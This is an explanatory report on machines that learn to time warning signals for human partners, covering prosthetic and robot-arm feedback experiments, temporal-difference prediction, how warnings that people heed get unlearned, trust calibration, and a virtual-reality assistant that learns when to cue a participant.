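# Machines that adapt their signals to a human partner, and what makes such signals reliable

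## What it means for a machine to adapt its signals to a person

Someone wearing a motorised artificial hand controls it by tensing muscles in the forearm, but can't feel what the fingers touch. If they grip a thin plastic cup too tightly, they find out only when they see its side buckle. A warning sound would help if it came while there was still time to let go, but Parker (2024) notes in *Learning to Partner*, a doctoral thesis on artificial limbs, that commercial prostheses seldom provide feedback of any kind.

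An engineer could add the sound in two ways. With direct feedback, a simple rule sounds a tone whenever the load on the hand's motor passes a set level. This involves no learning and works the same way on every grip, but the warning comes only once the pressure is there. With predictive feedback, a program learns from the motor's load readings to predict the load that is about to arrive, and sounds the tone when the prediction passes the level. This warning can come earlier, but it can also be for a squeeze that never happens. Much of the research on machines that adapt their signals concerns this tradeoff between earlier and more certain warnings, and Parker tried both kinds on people gripping deformable cups.

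In this report, a signal is anything a machine emits for a person to perceive and use, such as a vibration, a sound, a light, or a mark on a screen. A cue is a signal meant to prompt an action at a particular moment.

### What a machine can adapt

The prediction behind a signal is the easiest thing to adapt, because the program can correct it from sensor readings. If the program predicted a heavy load and a light one arrived, the next reading shows the error, and nobody has to label it.

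A machine can also adapt when it sends a signal. The same predicted squeeze calls for a warning if the wearer is holding an egg, but not if they are wringing out a sponge. No sensor in the hand measures whether a warning was useful, so a program that learns when to signal needs some other measure of success, such as whether the task then went better.

A machine can also adapt the form of a signal and its meaning. A program might find that one wearer notices a buzz on the arm while another notices only a tone. It might start with several meaningless sounds and assign each a meaning based on how the user responds. In these cases the correction has to come from the person, who may still be learning too and may respond differently from one day to the next.

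These fail in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them. A bad prediction produces false warnings. A bad decision rule can deliver excellent predictions at useless moments. A change of form can spoil a signal that was working, because whatever the person had learned about the old form no longer applies.

### How a program learns what is coming

A common form for the prediction is the general value function: a learned prediction of how much of some measured quantity will arrive in the near future, with later amounts counting less. Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022), in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, specify one by making three choices. The cumulant is the quantity to add up, such as motor load, or a 1 on every step when some event is happening and a 0 otherwise. The discount, written γ, is a number that shrinks the weight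 of each further step into the future. The policy is the way of behaving that the prediction assumes, which matters because the load on a hand depends on what its wearer goes on to do. If C₁ is the amount that arrives on the next step, C₂ the amount on the step after, and so on, the target is

G = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + γ³C₄ + …

and the general value function is the average G to expect from the present situation. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward. Value functions there predict future reward; the general kind puts any measurable quantity in reward's place.

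G consists entirely of the future, so a program that insisted on the true value would have to wait for it. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait. At every step it compares the old prediction with what has just arrived plus the new prediction, and moves the old one part of the way towards the new total:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [C + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here V is the prediction, C is the amount that arrived between the two moments, and α is the learning rate, which scales each correction. The bracketed expression is the temporal-difference error. In working systems, V is usually a weighted sum of many features of the situation, and the program adjusts the weights. The program can also keep a fading record of recently active features and use it to apply part of each correction to earlier moments.

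Suppose every grip ends in a crush worth 1, all predictions start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, and the program keeps no record of earlier features. The first crush raises the prediction for one step before it to 0.5 and changes nothing earlier. The second raises that prediction to 0.75 and the prediction for two steps before to 0.225. The prediction for two steps before doesn't pass 0.5 until after the fourth crush. Each crush extends the predictions back by one more step, so a machine that starts from nothing learns to warn just before the event first, and learns to warn earlier only after more crushes.

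*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) showed that the method works at some scale on a physical mobile robot. The robot followed the walls of a two-metre pen, passing a lamp on each circuit of about 40 seconds. Meanwhile, a laptop learned 2,160 predictions and updated them all about ten times a second. After two and a half hours, the prediction for a light sensor rose before the sensor reached its peak and fell before the light faded. The prediction was noisy, but it was close to the best one that could be computed afterwards from the full record.

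A prediction with discount γ covers roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. Each of the robot's steps lasted a tenth of a second, so discounts of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 gave time scales of about half a second, two seconds and eight seconds.

### From a prediction to a signal

A prediction is a number that drifts up and down, which is of little use to a person gripping a cup. Butcher and colleagues therefore convert it to a signal that is on when the prediction exceeds a fixed threshold and off otherwise. This is Pavlovian signalling, in which a fixed rule turns a learned prediction into a signal. The name refers to Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell that preceded food. Learning changed only the timing of their response.

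Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, add that a signal precisely defined in the machine need not mean anything in advance to the person who receives it. The cumulant, discount and threshold together define what "on" stands for, but a wearer who hears the first tone may not know that it means "heavy load expected within a second" and has to learn this through use.

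Suppose an event lasts one step and counts as 1, the discount is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and the program has finished learning. The prediction is 1 when the event is due on the next step, 0.9 when it is two steps away, and 0.81 when it is three steps away. In general, it is 0.9^(n−1) for an event n steps away. The prediction is still below the threshold at eight steps, where it is 0.48, but rises to 0.53 at seven steps, so the signal starts then. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the wearer gets 0.7 seconds of warning.

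Either setting moves that moment. These are the steps of warning that a perfect prediction of the same event would give:

| Discount | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 14 | 7 |

Two of the settings give seven steps, but they are not interchangeable. The prediction with the longer horizon also covers other, later events, and a threshold of 0.7 requires more certainty.

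The prediction is an average, so doubt about the event lowers it. If the crush follows only 60 per cent of the time, every figure shrinks to 60 per cent of its size, and with a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5 the signal starts two steps ahead instead of seven. If the crush follows less than half the time, the signal never starts. If the event is certain and counts double, the signal starts fourteen steps ahead. The prediction combines how likely the event is, how large it is and how soon it will come into one number, so the person who hears the tone can't separate them.

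Butcher and colleagues also describe a countdown, which predicts the number of steps until the event and turns the signal on when that number falls below a threshold. This gives time directly, but it averages too, so an event equally likely in four steps or in twenty yields a prediction of twelve, which is wrong in both cases. They say the best threshold depends on the time scale of the prediction, its accuracy, and the lead time needed for the response. Only the lead time can be determined from the task before learning starts.

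### How to judge a signal

A signal's effectiveness is easily confused with its reliability. A signal is effective if people do the task better with it than without it, or better than with a simpler signal. It is reliable if it is correct often enough, early enough and consistently enough for a person to act on it. For example, a perfectly reliable tone may have no effect if it repeats what the wearer can already see.

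Measuring the correctness of warnings starts with counting hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a warning followed by the event, a miss is an event without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning when no event was coming. When the event is rare, the hit rate alone makes a warning seem more reliable than it is. Suppose one grip in twenty would end in a crush, and a hand warns of 90 per cent of those crushes but also warns on 10 per cent of safe grips. In a thousand grips it gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about two warnings in three are wrong.

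Warnings are hard to score when people act on them. If the wearer hears the tone and loosens the grip, the cup survives, and the record shows a warning with no crush, just as it would for a false alarm. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know what would have happened without the warning, for example from a comparison without warnings or from a task whose events occur whatever the person does. The same problem affects the learning program, because the better its warnings work, the fewer crushes it has to learn from.

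Lead time, the time between a warning and the event it warns of, has to be long enough for the wearer to notice the signal, understand it and move. It can also be too long, since a tone that comes well before the danger leaves the wearer to guess when to act.

A learning machine has more trouble keeping its signals consistent over time. The same grip may trigger no warning in the first minute, a late one in the fifth and an early one in the twentieth. Each change may be an improvement, but it also changes how much time is left when the tone sounds. Unusual events also disrupt what a program has already learned. When Modayil and colleagues' robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, its light predictions got worse for a while before recovering.

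Whether a signal is correct is separate from whether the person reads it as intended. One wearer in Parker's crushed-cup experiment said that no warning had ever come without a crush, but the recording contained seven that did. Some of those seven may have prevented a crush.

A machine that is unsure should arguably stay quiet, and the threshold rule partly achieves this, because doubt lowers the prediction. But silence can then mean either that the program has learned that a grip is safe or that it has learned nothing yet and every prediction is still zero. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how much relevant experience the program has had, and a way to show it.

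Researchers still need comparisons to tell whether the signal was useful. Comparing it with no signal shows whether it helps, and comparing it with a fixed signal shows whether the learning helps. Without the second comparison, they may credit the learning with a benefit that any beep would have produced. Some experiments add an oracle condition, in which the signals are based on the true answer, to show how much a perfect predictor could achieve.

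*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formally defines the value of a signal as how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it optimally. When a machine assists a person, the relevant value is that of its signal combined with the person's own information, so even an accurate signal adds little if it duplicates what the person already knows. Actual performance can be worse than optimal because people misinterpret signals and give them too much or too little weight.

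### Why trust should follow the record

How much weight people give a signal depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, treats trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is behaviour, and for signals it means how far a person's actions follow them. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. A wearer can trust a tone but have no time to respond to it, or doubt it but still obey because they have even less confidence in their own control.

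Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the equipment can do. Lee and See's example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of too little trust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. They therefore advise designing for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Likewise, a wearer who relies on a warning tone more than its record justifies will repeat its errors, while one who relies on it too little will ignore some correct warnings.

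Some of the findings Lee and See collect seem to count against machines that learn during use. People continue to trust and rely less on equipment that was unreliable at first, even after it improves, and a machine that learns from scratch gives its worst signals first. A small fault with unpredictable results also damaged trust more than a large, constant one, because people can learn to work around a constant error. Lee and See even suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes do better overall than a more capable one its users can't understand, which is an argument for the fixed beep.

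It is uncertain how far this applies to devices that learn from their wearer. The research reviewed mostly concerned industrial controllers, cockpit aids and navigation systems, and the wearers in Parker's experiment did not dismiss a learned warning that was silent at first. There is also no safe minimum reliability to aim for, because estimates of the level below which trust falls quickly ranged from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system and the setting.

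### What builds up between a person and a machine

The measures described so far all test the signal. Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, proposed looking at the person and the machine as a pair. They use "communicative capital" to mean the mutual understanding that the two build through use, which consists of agreed meanings, habits, and the predictions each forms about the other. Like a business investment, it takes effort before it brings a benefit. For example, two people who stop a conversation to define a term lose a minute but save time later.

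Their clearest example involves a robot arm whose user could move only one joint at a time. A program learned to predict which joint the user would want next and switched to it automatically, with a sound to announce the switch. Users began to move the next joint before they heard the sound, because they had learned to predict what the program would predict. Users who understood how the program learned also tended to act in ways that helped it learn sooner.

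According to a later version of the account, which Parker reprints as a chapter of the thesis, this resource eventually lets the pair perform better than either could alone.

The idea mainly adds that the yardsticks should take time into account. A ten-minute comparison may favour a fixed signal over a learned one because the user is still getting to know the learned one. The idea also suggests that changing a signal's form has a drawback even when the new form is better, because the person can no longer use the understanding they had built of the old one.

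Communicative capital may be hard to measure. In the 2017 paper, Pilarski and colleagues ask whether anyone can identify the capital that a given pair has built, or whether the idea is useful mainly as a way of thinking. Their doubt seems right to me. If improved performance is the only sign of communicative capital, then the capital can't also explain the improvement, and ordinary practice would account for the same result.

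One way to separate the user's skill from what is specific to the pair would be to give a practised user a fresh copy of the machine. If the user does just as well, the gain came from skill, and if performance drops, part of the gain was specific to that user and that machine.

Parker's chapter suggests a less direct measure, the timing of gaze and hand movement, which may reflect how well a person can predict what the device will do. It also notes that people tend to expect machines to behave in fixed ways, and that keeping track of one that changes takes mental effort, which task scores may not show.

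Co-adaptation occurs when a person and a machine both change their behaviour in response to each other. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) note in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* that researchers sometimes use the term interchangeably with co-learning. Developing more shared habits does not guarantee that the habits are good. Pilarski and colleagues' 2017 list of open problems includes the possibility that the two sides will adapt badly, swing back and forth, or drift apart.

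## A robot arm that warns of contact before it happens

In the earliest of these experiments, people had a simpler task than gripping a cup. They swung a robot arm from side to side inside a box, without seeing it, and tried not to hit the walls. Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2014) reported preliminary results from five able-bodied people at the University of Alberta in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*. The same researchers gave a fuller analysis in *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (2019). They described it as, to their knowledge, the first study of real-time prediction learning in the feedback from a robotic limb to its user. The two papers describe the same tasks, settings and number of participants, so it would be unwise to count them as independent results.

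### A vibration before the wall

The arm was light enough to wear, but the researchers fixed it to a mannequin for these tests. Participants used a thumb joystick to move only its shoulder joint, at one constant speed, inside a box 27 cm square. They wore a sleeve containing small vibration motors like those in a phone, and the motor over the shoulder delivered the signals.

Each person did four five-minute tasks. In the first task, they practised pushing the arm against each wall until it bent, while the program learned from the readings. In the other three, they wore a blindfold and listened to music loud enough to hide the sound of the arm tapping the walls. They had no feedback in the second task, direct feedback in the third and predictive feedback in the fourth.

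The program predicted the electrical load on the shoulder motor, which rises when the arm pushes against something. It divided the joint's 300-degree range into 32 bins of about nine degrees each. For every bin it kept three predictions, one for each direction of movement and one for standing still. It updated them about 20 times a second with a discount factor of 0.92, so each prediction covered roughly the next twelve steps, or 0.6 seconds.

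With direct feedback, the sleeve vibrated when the load passed 420 on a scale that ran to 1,024. With predictive feedback, it vibrated when the prediction passed 900. The two numbers are on different scales because a prediction adds up load over many steps, so a steady load of 72 would give a prediction of 900. Relative to the largest values recorded, the predictive threshold was more sensitive, at 23 per cent of the maximum against 51 per cent for the direct threshold. Motor load jitters even when the arm moves through empty air, and the direct threshold had to be set above that jitter. The predictive threshold could be more sensitive because a prediction averages over many visits to the same bin, which cancels out much of the jitter. Both papers call the predictive threshold "less sensitive", an error Parker corrects in the thesis.

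The average motor load differed significantly across the three feedback conditions (F(2, 8) = 16.385, p = 0.001), where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the type of feedback had no effect. The load was lower with predictive feedback than with direct feedback (p = 0.038) or no feedback (p = 0.031). Direct feedback and no feedback did not differ significantly.

Low load alone would be weak evidence of skill, because a driver could keep the load low by holding the arm in the middle of the box. The position readings in the 2014 data make that unlikely, since participants with predictive feedback spent roughly equal time in each bin up to the walls. They tended to touch the wall lightly, whereas with direct feedback the arm bent visibly on both sides. With no feedback, some participants drifted towards one side of the box without knowing it.

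The predictive vibration therefore made contact gentler but did not prevent it. Whether that counts as success depends on the participants' instructions, which the two papers describe differently. According to the 2014 paper, participants had to approach the walls without touching them. According to the 2019 paper, they had to avoid hitting the walls too harshly.

Parker and colleagues suggest that direct feedback has little advantage over none if the only aim is low load. They reason, sensibly, that a direct signal starts only on contact and the driver still has to react. But five people are too few to show that direct feedback is useless. Average load fell somewhat with it, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that a larger sample might show a difference between the two conditions.

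Predictive feedback also always came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since participants improved much less between the second and third tasks, even though they had gained practice there too. The studies also compared an early vibration with a late one, without testing whether the early one needed to be learned. A designer who had measured the box could have set the sleeve to vibrate at two fixed shoulder angles, and the studies did not include that condition. They show that an early warning helped, and that a program could learn to give one without being told where the walls were.

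### How a heeded warning erases itself

In both studies the program learned only during the first task, and the researchers then froze its predictions. The 2014 paper says this was done to keep the comparison clear and that there are "no technical or algorithmic barriers" to learning during use. The 2019 paper repeats the remark but adds the problem that when the system successfully avoids collisions, it "forgets" that the walls are there.

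Freezing the predictions avoids this, but the program then can't adjust if someone moves the box or the driver develops new habits. The ability to adjust is the main reason for using this kind of learning.

The forgetting follows directly from temporal-difference learning. In a hypothetical example, a contact counts as 1,000, and early contacts have raised the prediction at the last position before a wall to 600. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount is 0.9 and the threshold is 400, as in the group's later experiment.

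As the arm nears the wall, the prediction of 600 exceeds the threshold and a tone sounds. The driver reverses before contact, so the contact signal is 0. The arm is now heading away from the wall, where the prediction is also 0, so the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 600, or −600. The program corrects the prediction by a tenth of this error, lowering it to 540. This makes the next warning less likely, even though the warning was correct and the driver responded correctly.

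| Pass | Prediction on arrival | Warning | Contact | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | yes | no | 540 |
| 2 | 540 | yes | no | 486 |
| 3 | 486 | yes | no | 437 |
| 4 | 437 | yes | no | 394 |
| 5 | 394 | no | yes | 454 |
| 6 | 454 | yes | no | 409 |
| 7 | 409 | yes | no | 368 |
| 8 | 368 | no | yes | 431 |
| 9 | 431 | yes | no | 388 |
| 10 | 388 | no | yes | 449 |

After four successful warnings the driver gets no tone and hits the wall. The contact raises the prediction again, but only enough for two more warnings. From then on the arm hits the wall on about four passes in ten. The prediction tracks the average outcome of a pass and hovers around 400, so contacts worth 1,000 each have to happen on about 40 per cent of passes. The rate depends on the threshold, but even with a threshold of 100 the arm would hit the wall on about one pass in seven.

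The prediction that contact is unlikely is correct, because it takes into account that the driver now turns back at the tone. But the driver needs to know what would happen if the arm kept going.

### Predicting what would happen if the arm kept going

Researchers call a prediction on-policy if it concerns the same behaviour that produces the data, and off-policy if it concerns some other behaviour. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) uses a simulated example close to the arm's situation. A vehicle moves along a track of eight positions towards an obstacle. In each of the last four positions it turns away half the time, so a trip that reaches them ends in a collision one time in sixteen. The program has to learn from this experience what would happen if the vehicle always went forward.

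If a collision counts as 1 and the discount is 0.9, the two kinds of prediction have these correct values:

| Position | Off-policy: always go forward | On-policy: turn away half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the off-policy prediction would trigger a warning at all four positions, while the on-policy prediction would trigger one only at the last. If the vehicle always turned away, the on-policy prediction would be zero everywhere.

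A program learns the off-policy values by weighting each piece of experience by how well the action taken matches the action the prediction assumes. Here a step forward gets a weight of 2, because the vehicle makes it half as often as the prediction assumes, and a turn gets 0. Turning away therefore doesn't lower the prediction about going forward, which is why Parker and colleagues expected off-policy learning to stop the forgetting.

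Off-policy learning can make better use of a few collisions, but it still needs some to learn from. Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2018), in *Online Off-policy Prediction*, state the main requirement that in every situation the learner visits, the actual behaviour must sometimes include the action the prediction assumes. If a driver always turns back at the tone and never goes forward from there, the program may retain what it learned earlier, but it gets no new evidence about the positions where the warning matters most.

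When a program combines off-policy learning with temporal-difference updates and an approximate description of the situation, its predictions can grow without limit. Gradient temporal-difference (GTD) learning prevents this by using a second set of weights to correct the updates.

### A test without a training period

Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) tried GTD on a real arm in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, first presented at a workshop in 2022. They replaced the hand of a different robot arm with a rod wrapped in conductive tape and lined a wooden box with the same tape, so that the program could detect contact electrically instead of inferring it from motor load. The program started every trial with all its predictions at zero and learned throughout.

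In the main tests the arm moved automatically. It swung until it received a signal, backed off a set distance, and swung the other way. It had no other information about the walls. The signal came when the prediction passed 400 or, failing that, when the rod touched a wall. Each method had five trials of 50 back-and-forth movements each.

The researchers compared GTD with two on-policy versions of temporal-difference learning. One kept no record of recently active features, as in the earlier studies. The other kept a fading record, set so that features active ten steps earlier were corrected at about 12 per cent of full strength.

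The version without a record needed the most contacts to learn where the walls were, and it kept hitting them often. GTD learned quickly but also kept hitting the walls often, though less than the version without a record. The on-policy version with a record did best of the three. It learned quickly and still hit the walls, but much less often.

The position readings show the forgetting across several bins. When the prediction in one bin faded below the threshold, the arm went on into the next bin, where the prediction was still high because the arm hadn't been there recently. The signal sounded there until that prediction faded too. The turning points moved outwards one bin at a time until the rod touched the wall, and then they moved back in. The margin had been shrinking for many passes before the contact, but a driver watching only the number of contacts would see a system that worked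 for a while and then failed without notice.

GTD's poor result surprised Parker and colleagues. They gave it one prediction for leftward and another for rightward movement, and each learned only while the arm moved in its direction. They suggest that this gave each prediction too little experience, and that the slower learning outweighed any protection against forgetting. In their readings, the GTD predictions shrank over repeated passes, much as the on-policy ones did.

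Too little experience would explain slow learning, but it doesn't fully explain why the predictions shrank. Another possible cause is how the update rule treats interrupted approaches, though the experiment did not isolate it. The arm may take several steps towards the wall within one bin. The prediction is the same before and after each of these steps, so with a discount of 0.9 the error is negative and a tenth the size of the prediction, and each step lowers the prediction slightly. Ordinarily the last step, into a bin with a higher prediction or into the wall itself, makes up for these reductions. If a warning turns the arm round first, that step never happens. The program ignores the turn, as intended, but it still learns from the shortened approach. At GTD's learning rate of 0.2, and leaving aside its correction term, 21 steps within a bin would lower a prediction of 600 to below 400.

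The choice of algorithm may also have mattered. Ghiassian and Sutton compared eleven off-policy methods on their simulated track. The two from the Emphatic-TD family, which gives some updates more weight than others to keep learning stable, learned fastest and reached the lowest errors. GTD, the only off-policy method in the arm experiment, was in the middle group. The arm experiment is therefore better evidence against GTD in that set-up than against off-policy learning in general.

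### Reading the prediction ahead of the arm

The remedy that worked better kept the learning rule but changed which prediction triggered the signal. In the earlier versions, the program updated the prediction for the arm's current bin and used that prediction to decide whether to signal. The look-ahead version still updated the prediction for the current bin, but based the signal on the prediction for a fixed number of bins ahead.

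Suppose the wall lies just beyond bin 8, and an early contact has raised the prediction in bin 8 to 600. With a look-ahead of two, the program checks bin 8 when the arm is in bin 6. The prediction is above the threshold, so the signal sounds and the arm turns round. The prediction in bin 6 fades because no contact occurs there, but the signal doesn't depend on it. The arm never enters bin 8, so the program never unlearns the prediction there, and it stays at 600.

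When the arm moved automatically, a two-bin look-ahead produced no contacts after the first one on each side. As intended, the predictions in the visited bins decayed while those used for signalling persisted. A one-bin look-ahead still led to occasional contacts, even though the relevant prediction had not faded. Parker and colleagues attribute these contacts to hardware limitations, namely play in the motors, the arm's momentum, and imperfect timing between parts of the system. The second bin gave enough margin for these errors.

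Look-ahead is in effect another way to answer the off-policy question, because the program reads the prediction for a bin the arm would reach if it continued. Choosing that bin is easy when one joint moves along one line. With several joints, or a driver who often changes direction, the bin a fixed number ahead may not be one the arm will reach.

The protection also makes outdated warnings hard to remove. Parker and colleagues point out that a program should forget some things. If someone moves a wall outwards, for example, warnings about its old position should disappear. With look-ahead, they disappear only if the driver ignores a warning and enters the supposedly dangerous bin, so a driver who always obeyed would keep avoiding a wall that was no longer there.

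### With a person driving

A single participant then drove the same arm with the thumb-stick of a game controller. The participant faced away from the box, wore noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise and the warning sound, and completed three trials with each method. The researchers left out GTD, reasoning that human control would only add to its problems.

The on-policy version with a fading record led to repeated contacts and did worse than it had with automatic movement. A two-bin look-ahead reduced the contacts, but Parker and colleagues still considered it inadequate. With a four-bin look-ahead, there was one late contact in one of the three trials.

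The remaining contacts had a different cause. The predictions stayed high at the ends of the movement, so the program had not lost what it had learned about the walls. But the arm kept moving through the warning bin during a software delay before the sound, and then while the participant reacted. On the pass that ended in the late contact, the participant moved straight across, without the pauses made before some other turns. The two-bin version had been dependable for the automatic controller but gave this participant too little time to respond.

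If a driver regularly overshoots into the bins that trigger the signal, those predictions can begin to fade as well. A look-ahead that is too short could therefore make warnings late at first and later cause the system to lose its predictions of the wall. If it is too long, the driver would turn back well short of the wall. The right look-ahead depends on the arm's speed, the equipment and the person, and in this study the researchers set it by hand.

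They propose that the program could learn this number too. A second group of predictions would estimate where the arm is about to be, and the program would signal if it predicted contact there. They describe the design without testing it.

The paper acknowledges that one participant can't show how well look-ahead would work for other people. It argues that a failure with one person is still informative because a learning device is meant to suit the individual who uses it. That is fair, but the same reasoning gives little support to the near-success with four bins, which could depend on this participant's habits. None of the arm studies included people with amputations, and Parker tested learned warnings in a task closer to daily use only in later work with a wearable hand.

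### Retraining on people who obey

Judging from the arm experiments, the same forgetting should affect other warning systems that learn from data collected while they are in use. Part of the mechanism is already familiar in hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When it warns of high risk, staff give fluids and medication that keep the pressure from falling. The program then appears, from the records, to have exaggerated the risk.

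That is a problem of evaluation, but retraining on those records could also make the program forget when to warn. Suppose a program flags 100 similar patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment, and staff prevent 50 of those cases. The records would then show 10 cases in 100. A new version trained on them without regard to treatment would put the risk at 10 per cent, and if warnings start at 30 per cent, it would not flag the next 100 such patients. If staff relied on the absence of warnings and did not treat them, about 60 would deteriorate, and a version trained on that group would start to warn again. On the robot arm, each such cycle takes a few seconds and involves a bump against a plank. In a hospital it could take months, and different teams might handle the training, the warnings and the treatment, so they might not see the connection.

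The risk depends on whether people can prevent the predicted event. A storm warning doesn't stop the storm, so a forecasting program can learn from what happens afterwards even if everyone takes shelter. The risk is also smaller if users ignore some warnings, since those cases show what happens without a response. But those cases may not be typical. If nurses ignore only the warnings that look implausible, the untreated patients will be healthier than the treated ones, and a program that learns from them will still underestimate the danger.

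Recording each warning and what people did about it would at least let the program separate prevented events from false alarms. This would not be enough if people always responded, because the records would then have no examples of what happens when they don't, which off-policy learning requires. Deliberately withholding some warnings would supply those examples. That is acceptable when the risk is a light touch against a box, but much harder to justify when a patient's health is at risk.

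Another approach is to predict something that stays on record even when the response succeeds. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing warning systems can produce paradoxical results when researchers evaluate new prediction models. They propose identifying when a patient enters a "risk state" instead of focusing on the later outcome. If the program can recognise that state from measurements taken before treatment begins, the evidence that the patient was in danger can remain even if treatment prevents the outcome. Researchers must still establish that the state is dangerous, which requires some knowledge of what happens to untreated patients.

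## An assistant that learns when to sound a cue

In the robot-arm experiments, the program learned where the walls were, but the researchers set how high a prediction had to be before the warning sounded. In *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2019) let a program learn when to sound a cue as well. Their assistant received the points its human partner scored after a cue, and those points made it more or less likely to sound similar cues again.

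### Six fruits and a short night

The participant wore a virtual-reality headset, held a controller in each hand, and stood on a platform floating in space. Six coloured balls, which the researchers call fruit, sat around the platform's edge. Each fruit went through a ripening cycle in which its colour changed and its value rose and fell smoothly between a gain and a loss of points. Touching a fruit with the right-hand controller harvested it, and one of two sounds marked a gain or a loss. A fruit left alone until the end of its cycle disappeared without affecting the score. Soon afterwards a new one dropped into its place at a random point in its own cycle, so the participant couldn't judge its ripeness by how long ago it had landed.

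All the fruit in a trial ripened the same way, but each new trial brought different colours and shifted the wave, so the participant had to relearn which colours to take. At regular intervals, a night of about 20 seconds hid the colours from the participant but not from the assistant. The participant could still see the shape of each fruit and reach for it, but harvesting at night without help was largely guesswork.

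The participant used the left-hand controller to teach the assistant. When the controller touched a fruit, the fruit vanished without changing the score, and the assistant received its colour and point value. The participant chose the fruit but didn't need to know its value. Each lesson used up a fruit that the participant might have harvested. The assistant used these lessons to estimate the value of any combination of hue and saturation. It was estimating a fruit's current value, unlike the predictions on the robot arm, which were about what would happen next.

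The study compared three conditions. The first had no assistant. In the second, the assistant followed a fixed rule, sounding a cue whenever it estimated that a fruit had a positive value, with a different sound for each of the six fruits. Under this rule, the assistant signals a fruit worth almost nothing just as it would one at its peak, and it can produce a lot of sound. If each fruit had a positive value half the time, an assistant with perfect estimates would signal three at once on average. In the third condition, the assistant learned when a cue was worth sounding.

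### Learning from the points

The third assistant was a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines can learn which pays best only by trying them. In the contextual version, the gambler also has a clue, such as a coloured light, about which machine is good at the moment. Similarly, the learner observes the context, chooses an action, and receives the reward for that action, but never finds out what reward another action would have brought.

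In the fruit task, the context was the estimated value of a fruit, and the two actions were to sound its cue or stay silent. The reward was the points the participant gained or lost by harvesting the fruit after a cue.

A standard update rule shows how this kind of learning works, here with invented numbers. Let H be the assistant's preference for sounding a cue at a particular estimated value. The probability of sounding it is

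p = 1 / (1 + e^(−H))

and after a cue that leads to a harvest worth R points, the preference changes to

H ← H + α × R × (1 − p)

where α is the learning rate, here 0.1. Suppose the assistant estimates that a fruit is worth 5 points and H is 0, so it is equally likely to sound the cue or stay silent. It sounds the cue, and the participant harvests the fruit near its peak for 8 points. H rises by 0.1 × 8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the probability of a cue at that estimated value rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

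Later the assistant estimates that another fruit is worth 5 points and sounds the cue again. The participant is busy elsewhere and reaches the fruit after its value has turned negative, losing 6 points. H falls by 0.1 × 6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the probability of sounding the cue drops to 0.54. After a few more late harvests, the assistant would rarely sound the cue for fruit with that estimated value.

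### More gathering at night, and more mistakes

The only participant was one of the paper's authors, who had practised extensively with the controls and the three conditions beforehand. Each condition had three 180-second trials, and the conditions always came in the same order: no assistant, fixed rule, learned decision.

The participant gathered more fruit at night with either assistant than without one. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, since it could not reveal the hidden colours. However, learning to interpret the cues appeared to cause multiple mistakes, especially at night and with fruit in less familiar positions.

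Pilarski and colleagues base their optimism about the learned cues on the score with all losses removed. They think it suggests that the pair could work well together once both had learned. This measure is too generous, because almost any assistant that prompts more harvesting will look good by it. Someone who grabbed 20 fruits blindly, gaining 5 points on ten of them and losing 5 on each of the others, would score zero, but 50 with the losses removed.

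They also suggest that adding cues gradually, as the learning assistant did, probably suits a person better than a strict fixed rule. That is plausible with six sounds to learn. But the participant had already spent nine minutes responding to cues from the fixed assistant before working with the learning one, so the study can't separate the benefit of a gradual start from the benefit of practice. In a later study of a hidden hazard, *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) randomised the order of the trials and concealed it from their participant.

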